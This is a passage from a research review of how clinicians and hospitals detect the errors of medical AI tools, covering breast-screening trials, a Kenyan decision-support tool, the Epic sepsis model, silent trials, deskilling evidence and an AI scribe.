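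No patient could be harmed in these experiments and no clinician could be sued, so clinicians may act differently in practice. An endocrinologist might confidently override an AI's suspicious thyroid flag in a written case but order the biopsy in her clinic. Most of these experiments end with a diagnosis or a rating, so they measure whether people detect an error but provide little evidence on whether they would correct it before the patient was treated. Testing that requires trials with real patients, which are scarce for language models. A systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, found only 19 randomised trials among those that used real-world data. A session of an hour or two also cannot show whether months of working with AI weaken the skills clinicians need to check it.

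## Trials of AI within clinical teams in live care

Breast screening offers the best evidence on whether a colleague catches errors that one clinician misses, and on how this affects patients. Many programmes already have two people read every mammogram. They record each reader's decision and later find out which women had cancer.

### How double reading and arbitration work

*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes the standard procedure in Australia, which is similar to that of many European programmes:

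1. Two radiologists read the mammogram separately.
2. Each decides either to clear the woman or to recall her for further tests.
3. If both clear her, she returns to routine screening. If both recall her, she goes to an assessment clinic.
4. If they disagree, a third, highly experienced reader makes the decision. This step is called arbitration.

Some programmes hold a consensus meeting instead of using a third reader. In the UK, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026).

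In a study of 805,206 women screened in England without AI, the first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, Diagnostic Imaging reported. Arbitration cut the final recall rate to 4.08%. The second reader alone identified 627 (9%) of the 7,055 cancers found.

Double reading therefore found more cancers than the first reader did and recalled fewer women. Someone rules on each disagreement between these readers, whereas the two reviewers in the earlier calculation never undid each other's mistakes. The 9% may somewhat overestimate what a lone reader would miss, because first readers may be less careful when they know a second will follow.

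Arbitrators also make mistakes. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that in 23% of the cancers detected by screening in Norway, one of the two readers had cleared the woman. Women cleared at a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer later than women cleared by both readers. Some of those cancers were probably visible at the time of the meeting.

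### MASAI: software decides who gets a second reader

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

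In the AI group, about nine in ten mammograms went to a single reader, which reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists in that group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group (ratio 1.29, 95% CI 1.09 to 1.51), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False positives did not rise significantly. Sánchez reports that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

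The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because detecting more cancers does not by itself show that women were safer. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, and they include cancers that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

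The ratio for later diagnoses was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that test. The results did not show a reduction, because the interval includes 1, although ecancer reported that AI cut later diagnoses by 12%.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer interval cancers:

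| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |

Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. The AI group's additional 1.2 diagnoses per 1,000 are therefore probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may help, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more hopeful, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Following the women for longer would help show how many cancers were of each kind.

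MASAI is strong evidence that the whole arrangement of software and readers works at least as well as double reading. It is much weaker evidence of what the readers contribute. In the AI group, unlike the control group, the software chose how many people read each mammogram and also showed them where to look. The single readers may have added a great deal to the software's marks or very little.

The trial also can't show whether radiologists missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked, as NHS readers did in the eye-tracking experiment. If they did, the other cancers the software found made up for those misses. To isolate the second reader's contribution, researchers would have to randomise low-scoring mammograms to either one reader or two, with the same AI support for both groups.

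MASAI's result also comes from one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in a Norwegian sample, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score was almost the same. A programme that used MASAI's rule with newer software would send a different set of women to a second reader, so it would need to check its own results.

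### Replacing a reader or adding one

Other prospective studies gave the AI a different place in the team.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found | Effect on recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaced one of two readers | 1.04 times as many (95% CI 1.00 to 1.09) | – |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Supported a single reader | 5.70 per 1,000, against 5.01 | No significant change |
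| PRAIM, Germany | Supported double reading | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | 37.4 per 1,000, against 38.3 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | Acted as a third reader | 7.5 per 1,000, against 6.8 | 838 women, against 689 |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the PRAIM figures from 463,094 women. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so part of the difference could reflect which mammograms radiologists chose to read with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but warns against using the result, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

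ScreenTrustCAD comes closer than MASAI to measuring what people contribute. Two radiologists and the AI each read the same mammograms, so the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found. The AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. By these figures, adding one radiologist to the AI raised detection by about 6%. "AI alone" still involved people, because a consensus meeting discussed the mammograms that the AI flagged.

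*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,356 mammograms at six German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI also read each one, and a consensus meeting reviewed any case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged. Together, the radiologists and the AI found 115 cancers. Both radiologists missed ten of these, and the AI missed 13.

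The 13 cancers that only the human readers found were arguably more important than those that only the AI found. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, whereas all nine invasive cancers found only by the AI had features of a slower-growing type. This difference could be due to chance because the numbers are so small, but it is a reason to keep human readers even where software finds as many cancers as they do.

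Radiologists and the AI also missed different cancers. Two radiologists together found 105 of the 115 cancers, while an average radiologist paired with the AI would have found 111. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody can count the cancers that all three readers missed. Still, the result fits the theory of independent checks if two radiologists miss the same cancers more often than a radiologist and the AI do.

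### When the panel overrules the AI

Adding the AI as a third reader gave the German consensus meetings 61% more work, since cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264. For the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, the outcomes were:

| Decision of the consensus meeting | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the woman | 149 | 10 cancers, 139 false alarms |
| Dismissed the flag | 712 | Unknown |

The meetings dismissed 83% of the flags that came only from the AI, compared with 51% of cases that a radiologist had flagged. The AI-only flags were also much less likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis (1.2% against 7.5%), which could explain the difference without any prejudice against the software. The main gap in the evidence is that Lehnen and colleagues counted the dismissed flags as negative, so any cancer among those 712 women would appear in the results as a correct dismissal.

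*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined what would have happened if AI had replaced the second reader for 50,000 women at two NHS centres. Its 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases in their normal way, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. The women's care had ended years before, so the readers' decisions did not affect anyone's treatment, but the researchers knew which women had later developed cancer.

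In 93 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI when it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. The next-round cancers are the hardest to judge, because a recall after the original screening might have found nothing.

The researchers then checked whether the AI had marked the right place. Of the 84 women for whom they knew the cancer's location:

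- 24 had a correct mark and no others;
- 20 had a correct mark along with marks elsewhere;
- 4 had several cancers, one of which the AI had marked correctly;
- 36 had no correct mark.

In the last group, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked healthy tissue, so an arbitrator who looked at the marked area had good grounds to dismiss the flag. The team layer failed most clearly for the 24 women with a single correct mark, because the arbitrators were shown the right location and rejected it. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. A similar-looking older image may have reassured the readers.

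The arbitrators also removed many false recalls, and the whole arrangement was no worse than two human readers within the study's 5% margin. But they discarded part of the AI's advantage in detecting cancer. Imperial College London reports that, in another part of the same research programme, the AI working as a reader detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54. The AI's extra finds are mostly cancers that people did not see, so a panel of people looking at the same image would have difficulty confirming them.

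A different test would provide new information. In the German study, further imaging and biopsies confirmed ten cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. Following up more of the AI's flags with a quick ultrasound might help some of the 24 women, though most of these ultrasounds would be unnecessary.

Local adjustment also matters. When the British programme ran the AI on 9,266 current cases in London, it exceeded the target recall rate and the researchers had to change their criteria, according to MedImaging. After that change, the AI still recalled more women than the human readers did. Digital Health reports that disagreements needing a third expert were more common between AI and a human than between two humans. A hospital that replaces a second reader with AI therefore needs more time for arbitration, which offsets some of the time saved on reading.

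### AI as the safeguard and the clinician as the author

With most clinical AI, the software makes a suggestion and a person checks it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed these roles. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, write the notes, diagnosis and treatment plan. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, checks each step in the background. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

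An advantage of this arrangement is that if the AI misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the AI, provided the clinician hasn't become less careful. But the AI isn't an independent check, because it receives only what the clinician has typed. If the clinician never asks about chest pain, the AI can't take it into account.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, it ran the tool as a silent trial, processing live patients' data without showing clinicians the output. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had access, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

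Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% CI 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). From the paper's figures, we can estimate that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it. These rates depend on how physicians judged the visits. They were strict, and pairs of them agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error.

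The tool did little until Penda's managers began to measure and encourage its use. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

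A patient died in each group during the study, and the AI had raised red warnings in both cases. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the silent group and could not see the warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen. The infant's clinician had the tool, but it was not displaying warnings reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

OpenAI funded this study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors were its employees. Most of the others worked for Penda. The study also found no significant difference in how patients felt. After eight days, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without AI said they were not better, but about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

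### What the randomised trial found

A more independent trial followed at Penda between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the study. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

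The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the group without AI. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77, favouring AI (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect, and they probably differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics.

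The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also could not rule out rare harms. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but patients in that group did not have measurably better outcomes over two weeks.

The trial also measured how clinicians respond when the AI checks their work. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. When AI serves as the safeguard, a person therefore still makes the final decision and can reject good warnings as well as bad ones.

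*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare estimate of how many AI errors clinicians stop in live care. The study reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before Penda introduced the traffic-light version. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 encounters. Clinicians kept that advice out of the final notes in 48 of them (42%), but it appeared in the other 67. In another 118 encounters, a risk in the clinician's first draft was gone from the final version. The tool seems to have removed more risks than it added, but this comparison assumes that the risks were equally serious.

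Research in Nigeria raises further doubt about judging such tools by the notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients and revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and provided the care. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

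The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought the plan closer to the physician's. They had less training than Penda's clinical officers, and most said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician. But the result suggests that part of the improvement measured at Penda could have been better writing rather than better care.

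Regulators played little part in overseeing AI Consult at Penda. Kenya's device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit, so Penda and its clinicians were responsible for checking it, along with the studies' ethics and safety boards.

### Reports that no person reads

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Some chest X-ray software instead issues the report itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal, and removes the image from the radiologist's list. Radiologists read the remaining X-rays and audit a sample of those the software reported alone. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* recommends this approach and gives the example of a certified tool made by Oxipit, one of the consultancy's clients. The example shows that the arrangement exists, but does not show how many errors the audits catch.

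Suppose one in every 1,000 of these automatic reports is seriously wrong, for example because the software has missed a lung tumour. Among 10,000 reports there will be about 10 such errors. If people audit a random 5%, they will check 500 reports, and the expected number of errors in the sample is

10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 errors is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The hospital would need to audit about 26% of the reports to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, and about seven of the 10 would still go unchecked.

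Even if an audit found no errors in 500 reports, the true rate could be as high as six in 1,000, which would mean 60 serious errors among the 10,000. Auditors could find more errors by choosing the X-rays the software was least sure about, but they could then no longer use the results to estimate the overall error rate. Tracing patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer would find errors that a small sample misses, but only after months or years.

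These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error they look at, which Penda's experience makes doubtful. Soon after Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in 2024, its quality team audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to judge. The physicians who reviewed the 1,469 records from later that year found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the 99 earlier cases would have been less than one in 1,000. The software or its use may have changed in between, but it is more likely that the two groups of reviewers had different standards for what counts as harmful.

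## Observation of AI systems after deployment

Hospitals rarely run trials of the AI tools they install. Staff learn about a tool's errors by monitoring it in ordinary use, though some tools may not be monitored. This can show what goes wrong and how long people take to notice. It seldom shows whether monitoring made patients safer, because there is usually no similar group of patients whose tool was not monitored.

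### Seven years of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that gave each patient a sepsis score, updated every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

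The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. For every 1,000 stays, the results work out roughly as follows:

- 66 patients developed sepsis.
- The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44.
- It also flagged 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so about 12% of its alerts were right.

Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one whose treatment the model could have improved.

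Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay but is a poor guide to when it began, which matters because a warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

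Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, so a later analysis may credit the model with a warning that came from the doctor. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations, from slightly worse than chance to good.

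The hospital researchers who documented the problem in 2021 had access to complete records and the training to analyse them. A ward nurse might have noticed that about seven in eight alerts were false alarms, but she could hardly have noticed the patients the system missed, because they were scattered across the hospital and had triggered no alert.

The 2021 publication came three years after the release of Epic's sepsis model, and the correction took even longer. Epic released version 2 in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The dates in the 2026 study imply that the University of Michigan, where researchers had shown how badly version 1 performed, kept using it for live alerts until about November 2024. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, by Epic's count, while 95 organisations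 with 731 hospitals used version 2. A hospital with no replacement ready may prefer a weak alert to none, but this is still a long time to take to correct a known fault.

The 2026 study covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, starting just after each switched to version 2. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

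| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that began within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1, which the hospitals kept running in the background, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But each hospital needs its own figures because results differed between sites. Michigan used a threshold of 14. If it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases, and a regulator or vendor working from the average result could not have warned it.

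The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan these were 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so the model flagged about 42% of everyone who developed sepsis there (0.60 × 0.70). Emergency doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help, since they were already ill when they arrived.

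Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but not the proportion of alerts that are false. Wong and colleagues suggest team huddles or bedside checks by nurses to identify the real cases. So even after the manufacturer has improved the model and the hospital has tuned it, the clinical team still does much of the work of catching its errors.

Watching a model in use is harder than testing it on old records, because its alerts change what people do. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompted those orders could be counted as correct. Conversely, if a doctor treats a flagged patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a mistake. The 2026 team found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes it less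 likely that many false alarms were counted as correct. They did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died.

### How much live monitoring has been published

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after its development. They screened 628 unique records, read 153 articles in full and kept 18. Only a few of these followed a tool while clinicians were using it. The others included tests on data from new hospitals, methods for detecting drift, and accounts of how hospitals organise their oversight. Most of the 18 came from high-income countries, and radiology was the most common subject.

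The same team's companion article, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), covers 25 earlier reviews. They consistently recommend monitoring but contain little evidence from systems in routine care and few controlled comparisons of monitoring methods. Published studies can therefore show what overseers noticed, but they rarely show whether patients benefited.

The count of 18 does not measure how many hospitals monitor their tools, since a hospital may review its sepsis alerts every month without publishing anything about it. El Arab and colleagues looked only for peer-reviewed articles in English and did not systematically search regulators' databases, vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, where much routine monitoring would appear. Even the 2021 evaluation of the Epic model is not among the 18.

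If an article on a new tool doesn't mention who monitored it after deployment, perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the article was about accuracy and didn't cover monitoring. To show that nobody monitored the tool, someone would have to ask the hospital or inspect its records.

### Bleeds, skin lesions and scans that never arrive

One easy way to monitor software that reads brain scans is to look for cases where it disagrees with the radiologist. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 330,000 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. A language model recorded whether each radiologist's report described a bleed, so that the researchers could compare the reports with the software's flags. Radiologists also re-examined 200 cases. False alarms were more common with one manufacturer's scanners and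 on scans with artefacts (distortions in the image).

A radiologist who dismisses one of these false alarms sees a single odd result. The link with the scanner shows up only when someone pools the results, which is the institution's job. Here the analysis covered several months of past scans, so it could guide later care but came too late to help the patients who had been scanned.

El Arab and colleagues report that Rohren's team also documented a probable case of automation bias. Comparing the software's flags with radiologists' reports is a poor way to find such cases, because the two agree when a radiologist accepts the software's mistake. Finding them requires someone to look at the scan again. One probable case is therefore evidence that the problem occurs in live practice, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

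Thomas and colleagues (2023) followed software that assesses skin lesions in British hospitals. According to El Arab and colleagues, the hospitals introduced the software in stages, with consultants giving a second read. They also tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of errors, and compared versions of the software after an update.

A consultant who doubts a "benign" result on second read can act before the patient is discharged. If the consultant also misses a melanoma, it may be found only when the patient returns months later, and only if staff connect the new visit with the old image. Second reads use up the consultant time that the software was supposed to save, so a hospital will be tempted to drop them once the results look good. It would then rely on tracking returning patients to find missed cancers, which takes longer.

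Software can also fail because it doesn't run properly or never receives the scan. Cook and colleagues (2026) monitored how much a service used its AI, whether images reached the software, which technical faults occurred, and user feedback. They found problems with the routing rules that decide which images go to which program, and they found that technical failures added to staff workload. The service responded by changing routing rules, fixing faults and replacing a model.

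Routing faults are worrying because clinicians can mistake them for normal results. Suppose a technician renames a type of head CT and the routing rule no longer recognises it. The software stops receiving those scans, so it stops flagging bleeds on them. A radiologist who has come to rely on the flags may be reassured when a scan has none. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the fault, because the model is as accurate as before.

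This kind of failure is also among the easiest to catch. IT staff who count the scans analysed each day could see the drop by the next morning, without knowing which patients had a bleed and without help from a statistician or research team.

### Silent trials

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool over time* (Schinkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive, so that doctors can avoid needless tests. Researchers at a hospital in Amsterdam checked the tool's performance every month between October 2021 and September 2022. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 and stayed stable even though the mix of patients changed. The checks gave the hospital evidence that the tool didn't need correcting.

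The doctors never saw the predictions, so this was in effect a year-long silent trial. That made the monitoring unusually reliable, because every patient had a blood culture that showed within days whether the prediction was right. If doctors had used the tool to decide whom to test, the hospital would have had no culture results for the patients the model called low-risk.

A silent trial is most valuable before a tool goes live. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent trial.

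The researchers found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. No child's care had depended on the faulty version. If the hospital had put the model straight into clinics, doctors would have received worthless predictions from a model with an excellent published result.

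However, a silent trial can't show how users would respond to the AI, such as whether doctors would read an alert, believe it, or search less carefully when there was none. A silent trial of the software in the NHS eye-tracking experiment would have recorded the cancers that the AI missed, but not that readers found fewer of those cancers with the AI than without it.

The remedy is to monitor the system as it goes live after the silent period, or to run silent and live groups at the same time, as Penda Health did in Nairobi. Running both groups at once raises an ethical problem, because clinicians in the silent group cannot see warnings that might help their patients. This happened with one of the patients who died at Penda.

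Silent trials can also be impractical. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the Epic model silently at the same time, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. According to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited by El Arab's team, no formal guidance exists on how to run a silent trial. Two hospitals that both claim to have run one may therefore have done quite different things.

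### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they can still do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on this from live practice. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They then used it for some examinations and not others. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

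The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, all without it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate among patients examined without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

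The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point things out and searched less carefully when it was off. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, so anything else that changed over the same winter could have contributed. The number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and busier doctors may look less thoroughly whether or not they have ever used AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

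The last row of the table is a further reason for doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Something such as the workload or healthier patients may have lowered detection in both groups. Loss of skill could also have lowered it in both, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The data cannot separate these explanations.

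Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A change in attention seems more likely, and it would probably be easier to reverse. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then having all of them work without it. The question is different for trainees, because they may never acquire the skill.

The study measured how often doctors found growths on their own, which is only indirect evidence about oversight. A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided would presumably also catch fewer of those the software misses, but the study did not test this. The researchers could see the decline only because the centres kept doing some examinations without AI. A hospital that uses the software on every patient has no such comparison, and the combined detection rate could look acceptable while the doctors' own contribution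 shrank. Regular sessions with the software switched off would let the hospital check, but would withhold a possibly helpful tool from some patients.

### An AI scribe that writes to the chart

People who monitor a risk score can later compare it with an outcome. Generated text often has no single right answer, so monitoring it depends more on what users report. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for Hyperscribe, made by the record-software company Canvas Medical. Hyperscribe uses audio from a consultation to make changes to the patient's record, such as adding a diagnosis or drafting a medication order.

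Between September and December 2025, clinicians who used the software with real patients submitted 107 comments. The most common complaint, made in 42 comments, was about faulty or incomplete entries, including treatment plans cut down to a single sentence. Another 22 comments were about the controls, such as a recording that users could not stop while it was paused. In eight comments, clinicians reported that the software had mixed up the people in the room. In one case, it recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's.

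That kind of mistake could affect a patient for years, and it is hard to detect for anyone who was not there. The clinician had heard the conversation and could recognise the error at once. The company's engineers then used stored logs to trace the error to a vague instruction about identifying speakers. They rewrote the instruction and changed the speech-recognition supplier. According to the paper, they resolved the problem within one release cycle, and complaints of this type dropped to two.

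In this case, a clinician corrected one record and reported the fault, and the manufacturer fixed it for everyone. This kind of handover between layers often fails to happen. It helped that users could comment within the software and that the company linked each comment to an investigation. The hospital or clinic hardly features in the account. It is unclear who would have noticed the pattern if the manufacturer had been slower or less interested.

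The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their monitoring improved the product. It may have, but the comments were few and came mostly from keen early users. The percentages are also not error rates. Estimating those would require knowing how many notes Hyperscribe wrote and how many errors nobody reported. Clinicians who have grown used to a tool may also stop reporting its smaller faults.

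Errors that clinicians overlook never appear in such comments. Shah and colleagues cite Asgari and colleagues, who found invented content at a rate of 1.47% in AI-written notes and judged nearly half of it clinically major. If each sentence independently carries that risk, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one invention. A busy clinician who skims such a note could easily sign it. Counting comments also gives every problem the same weight. Hyperscribe's own list of problems under investigation gives "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example, which is far more serious than a short treatment plan.

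As well as using comments, the company had twenty clinicians write scoring criteria for 823 cases, most from real consultations, and used these to compare seven versions of the software. This took 919 hours of clinicians' time, and testing each version cost about $3,600. A small clinic could not afford to do this for every tool it buys.

The scores show how much the quality of such a product depends on the companies that supply its language models. The first four versions, in which the company's engineers changed instructions and data structures, all had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth, which used newer language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had a median of 95%. Some of the engineers' changes fixed faults that users had complained about but made almost no difference to the median. Even in the best versions, about a quarter of notes scored roughly 80% or lower.

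The new models brought a large improvement in this case. A later update could instead introduce an error, and a clinic unaware that the underlying model had changed would have no reason to look for it. Canvas Medical could measure the effect because it had test cases ready before the update arrived. However, its employees led the study, and nobody measured whether patients received better or safer care.

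## Statistical studies of what monitoring can detect and how fast

A hospital that monitors an AI tool can get some figures within seconds, but these describe the tool's data rather than its accuracy. Comparing the tool's output with what happened to patients is far more informative, but can take months or years.

| Timescale | Signal | Failure it can reveal | Failure it misses | Layer that could act |
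|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Checks on each input | A missing blood result; a scan of the wrong body part | A plausible but wrong value; a wrong output from sound data | Clinician, if the software shows a warning instead of a score; IT staff |
| Days | Counts of alerts, outputs and technical faults | Scans that never reach the software; a jump in false alarms | Missed patients, who barely change the count | Institution |
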